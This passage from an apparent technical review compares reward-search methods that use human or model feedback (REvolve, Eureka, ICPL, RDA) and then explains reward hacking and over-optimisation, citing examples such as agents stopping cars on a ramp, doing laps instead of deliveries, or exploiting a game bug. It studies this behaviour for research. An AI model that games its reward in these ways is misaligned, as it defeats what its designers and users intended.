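A program that agrees with 24 out of 30 human judgements scores 0.6. Complete agreement scores 1, complete disagreement scores −1, and a program that assigns random rewards should score near 0. Computing the score requires no training, so the filter can check a reward with very little computation.

The filter had too little data. Ma and colleagues tested how well its scores predicted which trained agents the vision-language model would prefer, and found that it needed around 100 preferences to do clearly better than guessing. Their system gathers ten per round, so the filter had none in the first round and only 30 in the fourth, and they concede that it probably contributed little. REvolve's judges make 200 comparisons in the first generation alone. If a filter for driving needs a similar number, REvolve could have screened its later programs this way and avoided some of its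 50-hour training rounds without extra human effort.

The filter tests a reward on behaviour that earlier agents produced. An agent trained on the new reward may find behaviour that scores highly but appears in no recorded segment, and more data wouldn't remove this risk. Ma and colleagues note the lack of proof that rewards matching past preferences produce agents that people prefer.

### Stand-ins for people

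The Gran Turismo system uses a vision-language model for most of the judging. Ma and colleagues argue that collecting human feedback on every candidate largely defeats the purpose of an automated search, because the work grows with the number of rewards. To test the model, they had ten people who knew the game label pairs of agents from ten rounds. The model's judgements matched theirs 74% of the time when it had the recorded data, while the people agreed with one another 79% of the time. With video alone, which was all the people had, the figure for the model fell to 63%.

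*Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) describes RDA, a system in which a vision-language model does all the judging, working from images, and people contribute only a written instruction at the start. For a humanoid delivering a package, the instruction is to walk to the package, stand behind it, keep contact with it and push it to the target. The model, GPT-5, splits this into subtasks and writes rewards with one component for each.

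After training, RDA records several rollouts of each policy. For every rollout and subtask, GPT-5 returns a score between 0 and 1 and a written reason. For example, a policy might get 0.8 for standing behind the package because the robot walked up to it but didn't get all the way round. A reward's fitness is its average score over all rollouts and subtasks, and RDA keeps the reward with the highest average. It also summarises the reasons into recurring faults, such as throwing the package instead of pushing it, and uses these to revise the reward and any subtask worded too loosely. The scores correspond to REvolve's ratings, and the reasons correspond to its checkboxes but give far more detail.

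However, a plain average of subtask scores can favor the wrong reward function. Suppose one humanoid scores 1 for walking to the package, standing behind it and keeping contact, but 0 for pushing it to the target, which averages 0.75. Another scores 0.7 on all four subtasks, which averages 0.70. RDA would keep the reward function that produced the first robot, which never moves the package, but a person comparing the two videos would probably choose the second. RDA can partly correct for this, since the failed push would appear in the summary and the next round of reward functions could address it, but the selection step still weights every subtask equally.

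*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* recommends giving a vision-language judge the information it needs to assess success, such as the robot's velocity when the task is about speed. The Gran Turismo figures support this recommendation.

R* (Li, Hao and colleagues, 2025) needs no images because its judges are critic programs that its language model writes. The critics vote, and R* adjusts its rewards to fit only the comparisons on which the vote is confident. Voting is a good defence against random mistakes. If five critics were each right 70% of the time and made their mistakes independently, a unanimous vote would be right about 99% of the time. But critics written by one model are unlikely to be independent. If the model wrongly assumes that a fast robot is always better, all five critics may repeat the error, and the vote will then be confident but wrong. Human judges share blind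 spots too, but they bring in information from outside the language model that wrote the reward.

### Is this cheaper than RLHF?

Hazra and colleagues object to the amount of data RLHF needs. They roughly estimate that a search takes 1,400 comparisons, with ten judges each comparing 20 pairs in each of seven generations. For RLHF, they reason that the reward model would have to process video, which requires a large neural network, and they cite Kinetics, a collection of 650,000 clips used to train video classifiers.

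Kinetics is a poor comparison because networks trained on it learn to recognise actions from raw pixels, which is a much broader problem than telling good driving from bad in one simulator. A reward model for driving could use the same handful of numbers as REvolve's own reward programs, such as speed, distance from the centre of the road and the last few steering actions, instead of pixels.

The 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues is a fairer comparison. On simulated robots, where the reward model worked from the robot's state, they used about 700 human comparisons per task, half of REvolve's 1,400. On Atari games, where it worked from images, they used 5,500. Their clips lasted only a second or two, so 700 comparisons amount to less than an hour of footage. REvolve's comparisons, at 35 seconds per clip, come to about 27 hours. The longer clips do let judges see things that a two-second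 clip would miss, such as whether the car makes progress, and driving in traffic is harder to judge than a simple robot's gait. But on these numbers REvolve has no clear advantage in human effort.

Other systems ask for much less.

| System | Policies trained per search | What people supply |
|---|---|---|
| REvolve | 112 | 1,400 comparisons, plus checkboxes |
| ICPL | 30 | 49 comparisons |
| Gran Turismo | 20 | one written comment per round |
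| RDA | 20 or 40, depending on the task | a written instruction |

The best evidence that this kind of search can reduce the number of human comparisons needed comes from ICPL. Yu and colleagues tested it on nine simulated robot tasks against three methods that learn a reward model from preferences. All four methods reached the same score on the two easiest tasks. On the other seven, ICPL with 49 comparisons beat all three methods, even when they had 15,000. The labels in this test came from the benchmark's own rewards instead of people, so they contained no mistakes.

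Most of this saving probably comes from the language model's prior knowledge rather than from better use of preferences. Yu and colleagues also had GPT-4 write 30 rewards with no feedback and took the one with the best task score. On the same seven tasks, this also beat the three preference-based methods with 15,000 labels. For a simulated four-legged ant it scored 9.4, against 8.5 for the best of them, and for a robot hand 9.5 against 0.3. Someone without a task score would still have to find the best of the 30 by eye, which takes 29 comparisons. A reward model has to learn everything about ants or hands from its labels, whereas GPT-4 was already trained on a great deal of human writing about robots and rewards. The saving should therefore shrink on tasks for which a language model has little prior knowledge of good rewards.

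In RLHF, once human labels have been used to build the reward model, training can continue without a person. REvolve needs new human judgements for every generation, and volunteers in ICPL wait several hours between rounds while the next agents train.

The remaining argument for reward programs is that people can read them. An engineer who finds that the car brakes too late can look up the term for distance to obstacles, change its weight and retrain. With a reward model, the usual remedy is to collect more preferences and hope that the behaviour changes. But the code doesn't contain the judges' reasons. GPT-4 wrote every term and weight, and the judges only influenced which programs survived and which complaints went into the prompts. Someone reading the winning program can see exactly what it rewards, but can't tell which terms the judges cared about and which just happened to be in a program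 that won.

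## Does human feedback lead the search to better rewards?

Human feedback probably does lead the search to better rewards, at least where nobody has a good script for measuring success. But the experiments are small, and the largest, REvolve, doesn't show which part of the feedback helped, because its judges both chose between policies and commented on them. Other studies used only comments or only choices. Some studies had no judges and used a script to pick the policy with the highest task score. These simulated preferences are much easier to learn from than real ones because the script never makes a mistake.

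### REvolve's experiment

Hazra and colleagues tested REvolve on three simulated tasks. A car had to drive through a neighbourhood for 1,000 time steps without crashing, steering smoothly and keeping its speed between 9 and 10.5 metres per second. A humanoid had to run for 1,000 steps without falling, and the prompt asked for a human-like gait. A robot hand had to turn a handle and open a door within 400 steps. GPT-4 Turbo wrote all the rewards. The prompts used new variable names and never mentioned the simulator, to prevent the model from recalling a published reward.

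Hazra and colleagues tested two versions each of REvolve and Eureka, along with an expert reward. In the human version of Eureka, people's preferences determined the best program and their comments went into the next prompt, so it differed from REvolve mainly in keeping one program instead of a population. In the automatic versions, REvolve Auto and Eureka Auto, a hand-written formula calculated the fitness. For driving, the expert reward used four terms based on earlier work, and Hazra and colleagues list 17 sets of weights that they tried. For the other two tasks, they used the rewards that came with the test environments. The results cover two random seeds.

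For the final comparison, they took the best policy from each method and showed pairs of videos to new judges who had played no part in the search. They do not state how many judges there were. The driving videos also included an expert human at the wheel of a driving simulator. The judges' choices produced these Elo ratings:

| | Driving | Humanoid running | Door opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human driver | 1586 | – | – |
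| REvolve | 1575 | 1586 | 1594 |
| REvolve Auto | 1529 | 1514 | 1524 |
| Eureka | 1499 | 1557 | 1522 |
| Eureka Auto | 1411 | 1434 | 1443 |
| Expert reward | 1397 | 1407 | 1415 |

REvolve ranked first among the trained policies on every task. Hazra and colleagues write on their project page for an earlier, driving-only version that its car drives more smoothly than Eureka's and is better at following the lane and handling turns at intersections.

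The gaps are easier to interpret as expected win rates. In driving, REvolve is 46 points ahead of REvolve Auto and 76 ahead of Eureka, so judges should prefer its car about 57% of the time over REvolve Auto's and about 61% over Eureka's. Against the expert reward, REvolve should win about 74% of comparisons on each of the three tasks. The comparison with the expert rewards is a little unfair. For driving, REvolve tried up to 112 programs per search, compared with 17 sets of weights for the expert reward. The other two expert rewards were general-purpose, and nobody had tuned them for natural-looking running or skillful hand movements.

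The ratings imply that REvolve with human feedback would beat REvolve with automatic feedback in 57% of comparisons in driving and 60% in each of the other two tasks. For Eureka, the human version would win 62% in driving, and 67% and 61% in the other two. Human feedback therefore helped Eureka's greedy search more than REvolve's population search on all three tasks. Hazra and colleagues conclude that combining evolutionary search with human feedback is crucial, but these ratings suggest that each partly makes up for the lack of the other.

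All of these gaps are small compared with the noise in the ratings. A single win between evenly rated policies moves each rating by 16 points. If the final ratings come from a single pass through the results, a gap of about 50 points between two equally good policies would not be unusual after ten comparisons each. The 46-point gap in driving could easily be due to chance.

The overall pattern is harder to dismiss, because the human version is ahead in all six pairs of human and automatic versions, two per task. If the judges had no preference, that would happen once in 64 tries, so they probably did prefer these human-guided policies. It is much less certain that new searches would produce the same pattern, because two seeds give little information about how much searches vary.

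### The human-guided policies also won on the automatic score

REvolve's human-guided versions also did better than the automatic ones when Hazra and colleagues scored every method with the formulas that the automatic versions had been optimising. This check matters because people both chose REvolve's rewards and judged the results, which could have favoured it. The best human-guided driving policy scored 0.84, against 0.81 for the best automatic one. The best human-guided humanoid ran at an average speed of 5.67, against 4.71 for the best automatic one. For door opening, the scores were 0.81 and 0.64, equivalent to opening the door in about 183 steps instead of 302 if every attempt succeeded.

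This result is odd because, if human feedback worked only by choosing the survivors, selecting directly on the formula should have produced higher scores on it. It did not, so either the automatic searches did worse by chance or the human versions had some other advantage.

Both versions gave GPT-4 Turbo statistics on each reward component, but only the human version also gave it the judges' comments. The experiment therefore changed both who chose the survivors and the information the language model received before editing them. Hazra and colleagues did not test human selection without comments or automatic selection with human comments, so their results cannot be used to determine which change mattered more.

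The automatic fitness was also crude in two of the three tasks. The humanoid's score was its average forward speed if it stayed up for all 1,000 steps and zero if it fell. A humanoid that ran well for 990 steps and then tripped scored the same as one that collapsed at the start. The robot hand scored zero unless it opened the door. When most policies fail, as they may early in a search, such a formula barely distinguishes between them, while a person can quickly see which came closer to succeeding.

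But a script could also separate many of the near misses from the hopeless cases, by counting the steps before a fall or measuring how far the door opened. Hazra and colleagues suggest that sparse automatic feedback explains why REvolve Auto only matched the human version of Eureka on these two tasks. The experiment can't separate the value of human judgement from the value of having more information.

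Driving is the fairest test because its formula was much more detailed. It penalised collisions and otherwise averaged a score for speed and a score for staying close to the intended path. Human feedback still helped, but REvolve's advantage over REvolve Auto was smallest here, at 0.03 on the formula and 46 rating points. The formula still had no term for smooth steering, although the task description required it and the judges could comment on it. Adding such a term might have narrowed the remaining gap.

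### Better policies, not necessarily better code

All of these scores measure policies, and the reward programs themselves are less impressive. As an earlier section described, the best driving reward from the human-guided search has a speed term that, as printed, works backwards. The other two winning programs that Hazra and colleagues print have similar faults.

In the door-opening reward, the term for the distance d between palm and handle is

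−exp(−d/10)

This equals −1 when the palm touches the handle and about −0.95 when it is half a metre away, so the reward is slightly higher when the hand stays away from the handle. The humanoid's reward includes a penalty for having its torso below 1 metre or above 2 metres, but the penalty shrinks as the torso moves further out of range, from about 0.61 at a height of 1 metre to only 0.27 at 0.2 metres.

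Neither fault seems to have done much damage. The door-opening reward pays a bonus of 100 for success, which far outweighs a difference of 0.05, and the humanoid's run ends as soon as its torso leaves the permitted range. The judges saw only videos, which looked good, so they had no reason to object. REvolve Auto's best driving reward has its speed term the right way round. These three programs don't show that human selection leads to better code, though they are too few to show that it leads to worse code.

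Independent tests have not settled whether human feedback leads the search to better rewards. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* contains the strongest independent comparison of these methods, but it used automatic scores throughout, so its good result for REvolve is not evidence for or against using human judges.

### Comments without choices

Eureka's experiments with human feedback come closer to isolating the effect of comments. To teach a humanoid to run, Ma and colleagues replaced the automatic summary with a person's comments in everyday language. GPT-4 wrote only one reward per round, so the comments could affect the search only by changing GPT-4's next edit.

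Ma and colleagues then asked 20 students who had not worked on the research to compare two videos, shown in random order, of this humanoid and the one trained with the best reward from the fully automatic search. A large majority preferred the humanoid trained with human comments, although it ran a bit slower. Ma and colleagues describe its gait as safer and more stable, as requested in the comments.

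The automatic search, which used forward speed as its fitness and had 16 candidates per round, found a fast runner, but most of the 20 students preferred the slower humanoid. This is good evidence that comments can steer a search towards something its metric leaves out. However, all the students compared the same two humanoids. More voters would make this preference more certain, but wouldn't show whether a second search with different comments would also work.

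Ma and colleagues also started Eureka from the benchmark's human-written reward on several two-handed tasks. On every one, the final reward beat both the human-written reward and the one Eureka produced from scratch, even where the human-written reward was poor. They suggest that designers usually know which variables matter but are less good at turning them into a reward. A script measured success in this test, so no human judges took part.

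Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Text2Reward*, report two smaller demonstrations with human comments, which the researchers gave themselves. To match what an ordinary user would see, they looked only at a video of the policy and its learning curve, not at the code.

In the first demonstration, a robot arm had to pick up a cube, place it on another and let go. GPT-4's first attempt at a reward often failed to teach this reliably. The researchers gave two rounds of comments on six rewards, three written from the instruction alone and three written with an example from another task. Comments could raise the success rate of the example-based rewards from 0% to 100%. The instruction-only rewards started out worse and improved less. Comments seem to work best on a reward that is already roughly right, probably because a video of a robot failing completely gives a viewer little to correct.

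This is a before-and-after comparison, so it doesn't show how much the comments contributed. GPT-4 might have fixed some of the rewards if the researchers had told it only that the robot failed and asked it to try again.

The second demonstration is simpler and, in a way, more convincing. The instruction was for a four-legged robot to lie down, and it did, but the wrong way up. A user could then say which way up the torso should be, and the next reward produced the right posture. The first reward had not exactly failed, because the instruction never mentioned this. Only the user knew which posture was wanted, so more compute or a cleverer search could not have supplied that information.

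### Choices without comments

In ICPL, people give feedback only by picking the best and worst of six videos in each round, with no written comments. Yu and colleagues tested it first with simulated preferences and then with real people, and the results differed.

In the simulated test of ICPL, a script picked the best and worst reward by the task score of the trained policy. Yu and colleagues compared ICPL with a version of Eureka that wrote six working rewards per round and had the actual score in its prompt. The two performed about equally, with ICPL ahead on four of the nine tasks, Eureka ahead on two, and ties on three. Hiding the numbers and revealing only which rewards were best and worst therefore did little harm to performance. ICPL with simulated choices also beat 30 rewards written without feedback on six tasks and tied with them on the other three.

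For the test with real people, Yu and colleagues recruited seven student volunteers aged 19 to 30. Five worked on tasks from the simulated test and two on a new jumping task. The researchers left out three tasks that GPT-4 could solve without feedback. They also left out one in which a robot dog had to follow random commands, because viewers couldn't tell from the videos whether it had obeyed.

Each experiment took two to three days. The table shows the best task score from five searches, with higher scores being better.

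| Task | No feedback | Simulated choices | Real people's choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter | −0.041 | −0.020 | −0.018 |
| Ant | 9.35 | 12.04 | 11.14 |
| Humanoid | 8.31 | 9.23 | 8.39 |
| Shadow Hand | 9.48 | 13.23 | 10.74 |
| Allegro Hand | 23.88 | 25.03 | 24.13 |

Scores were higher with feedback from real people than without feedback on all five tasks. The gain was about the same as with simulated choices on the quadcopter, but smaller on the other four. The volunteers achieved about two-thirds of the simulated gain on the ant, a third on the Shadow Hand and only 9% on the humanoid. Yu and colleagues count only three of the five tasks as improvements, which seems right. The standard deviation across searches was more than six points for the Allegro Hand, so a gain of 0.25 on that task isn't evidence of improvement.

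The real and simulated tests also differed in two ways that could bias the comparison in opposite directions. GPT-4o wrote the rewards in the trials with people, while an older version of GPT-4 wrote them in the simulated test, and the same no-feedback figures appear with both. Some of the apparent benefit of human choices could therefore come from the newer language model. However, a script picked the final winner by task score in the first two columns, while the volunteers had to pick theirs by eye, so they could lose points at the last step even if the search had gone well.

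One volunteer's choices on the humanoid task show how errors arise. The aim was to make the humanoid run as fast as possible, and the six policies in the first round had true scores between 0.19 and 5.94. The volunteer rightly rejected two that mostly spun on the spot and two that were slow. But the remaining two ran in slightly different directions, which made their speeds hard to compare, and the volunteer picked the one that scored 4.52 over the one that scored 5.94. In the fourth round the volunteer again missed the best policy. The chosen scores still rose from 4.52 to 6.98 over five rounds, with one dip, so the search can improve despite some mistakes. However, a script that selected policies by true score would have started the second round from a better reward.

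People mostly did worse than the script here, which is unsurprising because these tasks have a precise score and judging speed by eye is a poor substitute for measuring it. Human judgement should do best on tasks without a score, so the jumping task is a much better test of it.

### Judging a human-like jump

Yu and colleagues asked for a humanoid that jumps like a real person, a goal that no simple formula captures. In an early round, a volunteer chose a humanoid that tried to jump with both legs, and later rounds built on that choice. By the fifth and sixth rounds, the humanoid was bending both legs and lowering its upper body before it jumped.

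The baseline was a search with no human feedback along the way. GPT-4o wrote 180 rewards in five separate runs of 36, and a volunteer then picked the best resulting video. Another 20 volunteers, again all students, compared the jump in that video with the one from ICPL, in random order, and 17 preferred the ICPL jump.

This result is the most relevant to whether people improve the search itself. Both jumps benefited from human judgement, but for the first, someone only picked a favourite from 180 at the end, while for the second, human judgement came in every round and influenced which rewards GPT-4o wrote next. The second jump won the vote 17 to 3, which would be very unlikely if people had no preference.

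The test has the same weakness as Eureka's vote, since all 20 people saw the same two videos. One volunteer with good judgement, or one lucky reward in an early round, could explain the result. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that having few participants may limit how far their findings generalise. Still, the volunteer gave no written comments, so choices alone were apparently enough to improve the jump.

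### One comment per round

In the Gran Turismo study, a vision-language model chooses between the trained agents and a person only comments on the winner. Ma and colleagues tested the system against GT Sophy, a superhuman racing agent. Experts in reinforcement learning and game design had refined GT Sophy's reward function over time. Ma and colleagues also compared the agents with a human player who has more than 25 years of experience in the series and regularly ranks in the top 5% worldwide.

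During the search, each agent trained for 300 epochs (fixed blocks of training). This was usually long enough to compare the agents, but probably too short for them to finish learning. New agents then trained with the winning reward for 1,500 epochs. Training a standard GT Sophy agent for about that long takes roughly ten days on one A100 processor and a dozen PlayStation 4 consoles. Ma and colleagues ran ten searches, all with one car on one track.

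They report agents competitive with GT Sophy, and new driving behaviours produced from written instructions. Matching a reward that took experts a long time to develop, with very little human effort, is impressive. But it is weaker evidence for human feedback than REvolve or ICPL. It is unclear how much the person contributed, and as one of the researchers, that person presumably knew better than most users what makes a comment useful. Some of the published racing statistics also cover only the best five of the ten searches, so they indicate what the system can achieve rather than what a typical search delivers.

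## Why can optimising a slightly wrong reward harder make behaviour worse?

Suppose a designer scores four driving policies twice, once with a proxy reward and once with the intended objective, although in practice nobody can compute the second score.

| Policy | Proxy | Intended |
|---|---|---|
| A: drives slowly and keeps stopping | 4 | 4 |
| B: drives at a normal speed | 7 | 7 |
| C: drives briskly and smoothly | 9 | 8 |
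| D: circles a quiet roundabout | 12 | 2 |

The proxy ranks A, B and C correctly. A designer who had seen only these three would have good reason to trust it, since the correlation between the two scores is 0.99. Including D lowers the correlation to −0.25. The proxy hasn't changed, but the sample now includes behaviour that it scores wrongly.

Whether D matters depends on the optimiser. A weak learning algorithm or a short training run may only reach C, in which case the proxy has worked as intended. An optimiser that can reach D will choose it, because 12 is the highest score available, so the stronger optimiser produces the worse driver.

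Checking the proxy against familiar behaviour gives little protection, because optimisation selects policies for high proxy scores rather than at random. A policy can score highly because it drives well or because the proxy overrates it, and a wider search has more chances to find policies that are overrated.

### When is a proxy hackable?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. Two reward functions are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

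J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Here J₁(π) is the average total reward that π earns under the first reward function, and J₂(π) is the same for the second. In other words, switching from π to π′ raises one score and lowers the other. Switching from C to D does this, so the proxy in the table is hackable. If A, B and C were the only possible policies, the proxy would be unhackable.

Skalse and colleagues proved that, if the set of policies contains an open set, a proxy can be unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the intended objective does or gives every policy the same score. Neither kind is much use, because the first is already a correct reward and the second cannot distinguish between policies. Roughly, a set contains an open set if it includes some policy whose action probabilities can all shift slightly in any direction without leaving the set. The set of all policies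 meets this condition. So does the set of all policies that come within some fixed margin of the best proxy score, so ruling out policies that score badly does not make any other kind of proxy unhackable.

The proxy is hackable even without D, because a policy can mix A and C. For example, a policy could toss a weighted coin before each trip, then drive like C 70% of the time and like A 30% of the time. Its average proxy score would be 0.7 × 9 + 0.3 × 4 = 7.5, and its average intended score would be 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 4 = 6.8. B scores 7 on both, so the mixture beats B on the proxy but loses to it on the intended objective.

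This can be avoided only if every mixture of A and C that matches B on one score also matches it on the other. If that holds for all policies, the two rewards must rank them in the same order. A policy that depends only on the current state cannot base its later actions on a coin toss from the start of the trip, so Skalse and colleagues needed a separate proof for such policies, but the conclusion is the same.

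The theorem assumes a finite number of states and actions, and a reward that depends only on what is happening now. Strictly, it does not cover a simulator in which cars have continuous positions and speeds.

The result is more encouraging for a finite list of policies. If the policies don't all behave identically, every reward function can be paired with a non-trivial, unhackable proxy that ranks them differently, for example by treating two of them as tied. Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that either cleans or skips each of three equally important rooms. A proxy that rewards cleaning only the attic and bedroom is unhackable, but one that rewards cleaning only the attic is hackable because it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen together.

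The inner loop of reward search adjusts a neural network's weights continuously, which is closer to the setting of the first theorem. The outer loop compares a finite list of trained policies, up to 112 in REvolve, so an unhackable fitness score is at least possible there. But the second theorem guarantees only that such a score exists, and gives no reason to think that a particular designer or group of judges has found it.

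The definition is very strict, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. It calls a proxy hackable if it could lead to worse behaviour, though many such proxies never will. The coin-tossing driver loses only 0.2 points to B, which hardly anyone would call reward hacking. The definition also counts policies that no optimiser would ever find. For example, a dishwashing reward is hackable if some policy neglects the dishes and solves climate change instead, but no robot learning to wash dishes will find that policy.

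Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, propose a definition closer to an engineer's concerns. They require the proxy to correlate with the true reward on the behaviour of a base policy, such as ordinary human driving. The proxy is hackable if the best policy under it earns less true reward than the base policy. If B is the base policy, the proxy is hackable because D scores 2 on the intended objective and B scores 7. If D scored 7.5, the proxy would not be hackable by this definition, but it still would be by the stricter one, because C scores 8. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses the looser definition for one of its guarantees.

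### Why progress turns into decline

These definitions cover when a proxy can fail. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) gives a geometric explanation of why the intended score so often rises first and falls later. Goodhart's law is the informal principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people start aiming for it.

Karwowski and colleagues describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting less. A policy's expected reward is the sum of these frequencies, each weighted by the reward for that state and action. All the possible lists of frequencies form a solid shape with flat faces and sharp corners, and each reward function corresponds to a direction through it. The angle between two directions measures how much the rewards differ, ignoring any parts that don't affect how they rank policies.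 At 0°, the two rewards rank all policies identically. Below 90°, a step straight along one reward's direction also increases the other reward.

Training on a proxy is roughly like walking in the proxy's direction from somewhere inside the shape. As long as the angle between the proxy's direction and the true reward's direction is below 90°, the true reward rises too. Eventually the path hits a face and has to turn along it, in whichever direction still increases the proxy. Moving in that direction may lower the true reward.

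A delivery robot can show how optimising a slightly wrong reward harder makes behaviour worse. The robot has 12 minutes, and each delivery takes two minutes while each lap of the yard takes one. The designer wants deliveries, but the proxy reward gives one point for each delivery and one for each lap, perhaps because the designer thought laps would teach the robot to keep moving.

Before training, the robot wastes most of its time and makes one delivery and one lap, which earns 2 points on the proxy. As it learns to waste less time, it does more of both, until it makes four deliveries and four laps, earns 8 points and is busy for the full 12 minutes. From here it can gain a point only by giving up one delivery for two laps. If training continues, it ends up with 12 laps, 12 points and no deliveries.

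On a graph with deliveries on one axis and laps on the other, the two rewards are 45° apart. Suppose the designer notices the problem and cuts the value of a lap to 0.51 points. The angle shrinks to 27°, but fully optimised training still produces 12 laps and no deliveries, because 12 laps are worth 6.12 points and six deliveries are worth only 6. Cutting the value of a lap by another 0.02, to 0.49 points, leads the robot to make six deliveries and no laps, which is the best possible result.

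Karwowski and colleagues find the same kind of threshold in an example with two states and two actions. When the angle between the true and proxy rewards passes a critical value, the best policy under the proxy jumps from one corner of the shape to another. A small error in a reward can therefore be harmless or very harmful, depending on whether it moves the optimum to a different corner.

The proxy also rises more slowly after each turn. The robot gains six points by using its idle time, but after that it gains only one point for each delivery it gives up. Karwowski and colleagues use this slowdown to decide when to stop training early.

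To see how often the decline happens, they generated many small artificial environments, including grids, random networks of states and branching trees. In each one they drew two reward functions at random, treated one as the true reward, and blended the two in different proportions to get proxies at various distances from it. As they optimised the proxy harder, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments, so the effect was common but did not occur in most cases. This figure does not estimate the risk an engineer faces, because nobody designed these proxies and even a tiny drop counted.

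### More capable agents, worse results

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, had already run one of the first systematic experiments on more realistic tasks. They wrote nine faulty proxy rewards across four simulators: road traffic, pandemic response, insulin dosing and the Atari game Riverraid. They also wrote a true reward for each task, which they used only to measure the damage. Then they trained agents on the proxies and varied how capable the agents were, mainly by changing the size of the neural network.

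In the clearest example, cars join a highway from a ramp. The true reward was based on short commutes, but the proxy used average speed. Small networks learned to merge the cars by slowing the highway traffic slightly. Larger networks learned to stop the cars on the ramp, so those cars never finished their commutes. This raises the average speed because there are far more cars on the highway than on the ramp. If 20 cars travel at 30 metres per second and one is stationary, the average is 28.6, which is higher than if all 21 slowed to 28 to let one another in.

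Five of the nine proxies led to lower true reward as the networks grew. In four of these, the drop was abrupt and came with a different kind of behaviour, which Pan and colleagues call a phase transition. A designer who tested the traffic proxy with small networks would have seen sensible merging and had little warning of how a larger network would behave.

Pan and colleagues compared the proxy and true rewards over 30 rollouts of each policy they checked. The two were positively correlated in most cases, including some where the policy was hacking the reward, so weak correlation does not explain these failures. The correlation was usually lower after training than near the start, as expected if training moves the policy towards behaviour that the two rewards score differently.

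Two of the five failures depend heavily on the choice of true reward. In the pandemic simulator, the larger network imposed restrictions earlier and so kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low. This counted as worse only because the true reward included a political penalty for acting before people could see the danger. In the insulin task, the larger network reduced medical risk but spent more on insulin, and the true reward was the patient's expected cost. Many people would prefer both policies, so the three traffic failures are better evidence of reward hacking.

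The other four proxies did no such harm as the networks grew. One gave too little weight to harsh acceleration in traffic, and another to health in the pandemic. A third rewarded the plane in Riverraid for surviving while shooting as little as possible, although the true reward was the game score. Larger networks shot less, but they flew better and survived much longer, which satisfied the proxy and also let them pass more checkpoints and score more points.

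This is probably also why some of the faulty reward programs in the previous section, such as the one for opening a door, produced good policies. In terms of the delivery robot example, these rewards were wrong but still on the right side of the threshold.

A proxy that is harmless in one test can do damage in another. The fourth harmless proxy, also for Riverraid, gave too little weight to smooth movement. Larger networks did not make it fail, but when Pan and colleagues varied the length of training on what appears to be the same proxy, the true reward eventually fell. Some agents trained to avoid shooting also found a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level, where it could survive without doing anything.

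### Measuring over-optimisation

Pan and colleagues showed that more optimisation can hurt, but not how much is too much. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this for language models trained to follow instructions. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they replaced people with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, called the gold model. They used it to compare 100,000 pairs of answers, trained smaller reward models on these comparisons, optimised answers against the smaller models, and checked the results with the gold model.

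In one of their methods, best-of-n, a language model writes n answers to a prompt, and the small reward model picks the one with the highest score. With n = 1 there is no optimisation, and a larger n means more optimisation.

Gao and colleagues measure the amount of optimisation by how far the resulting policy has moved from the original one. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y) · log(π(y) / π₀(y))

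The sum runs over all possible answers y, and the logarithm is natural. The original policy gives answer y with probability π₀(y), and the optimised policy gives it with probability π(y). KL is zero if the two policies are identical. If the optimised policy always gives the same answer, and the original gave that answer one time in 100, KL is log 100, or about 4.6.

For best-of-n there is an exact formula:

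KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

To derive the formula, let u be the share of the original policy's answers that score below a given answer. Choosing the best of n multiplies that answer's probability by n · uⁿ⁻¹. The formula is the average of this factor's logarithm over the winning answers.

Gao and colleagues then found that the gold score followed a simple curve:

R(d) = d(a − b · d), where d = √KL

R is the improvement over the original policy. The constant a sets how quickly the answers improve at first, and b sets how strongly the proxy's errors lower the score later. This form, chosen using values of n up to 1,000, still predicted the gold score well when tested on values up to 60,000.

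If a = 1 and b = 0.2, for example, the curve peaks at d = a/(2b) = 2.5, where KL is 6.25 and n is about 1,400.

| Answers compared (n) | d | Improvement R |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 1.16 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.58 | 1.02 |

Most of the benefit comes from the first hundred answers. Beyond 1,400 answers, selecting with the small reward model still yields higher proxy scores, but the selected answers are worse. The decline is slow because d barely grows as n increases. With these constants, it would take about 200 billion answers to cancel the whole improvement.

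Reinforcement learning can move much further from the original policy, since each update starts where the last one ended. Gao and colleagues fitted a slightly different curve to the gold score under reinforcement learning, R(d) = d(a − b · log d), and again found that it rose and then fell.

Random error in the proxy is not enough to explain the fall. Suppose the proxy score were the gold score plus independent noise, and both the gold score and the noise followed bell curves. Selecting for high proxy scores would then partly select for lucky noise, so the answers would be less good than their proxy scores suggested. The gold score would rise more slowly than the proxy score, by half as much if the noise varied as much as the gold score, but it would keep rising.

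Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to answers unlike those the proxy reward model was trained on. For example, longer answers might be better throughout the training data, so the reward model learns to score longer answers higher. Optimisation then produces answers far longer than any in the data, at lengths where adding more no longer helps.

Larger reward models and more comparisons both improved gold scores and reduced over-optimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models did little better than chance. Making the policy larger did not make over-optimisation worse, as gold scores peaked at almost the same KL for policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. This seems to conflict with the results of Pan and colleagues, but Gao and colleagues compared only two sizes. Both of their policies were also language models that could already write reasonable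 answers before optimisation, whereas the networks in the traffic simulator had to learn everything from the faulty reward.

Gao and colleagues could not measure the error that human labels add. In their experiment, the gold model was the intended objective by definition, so the curves describe only the gap between the small reward models and their labels. In practice, labels come from people, who may choose an answer that looks right but is wrong, so the labels themselves can differ from the intended objective.

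### Does the curve apply to reward programs?

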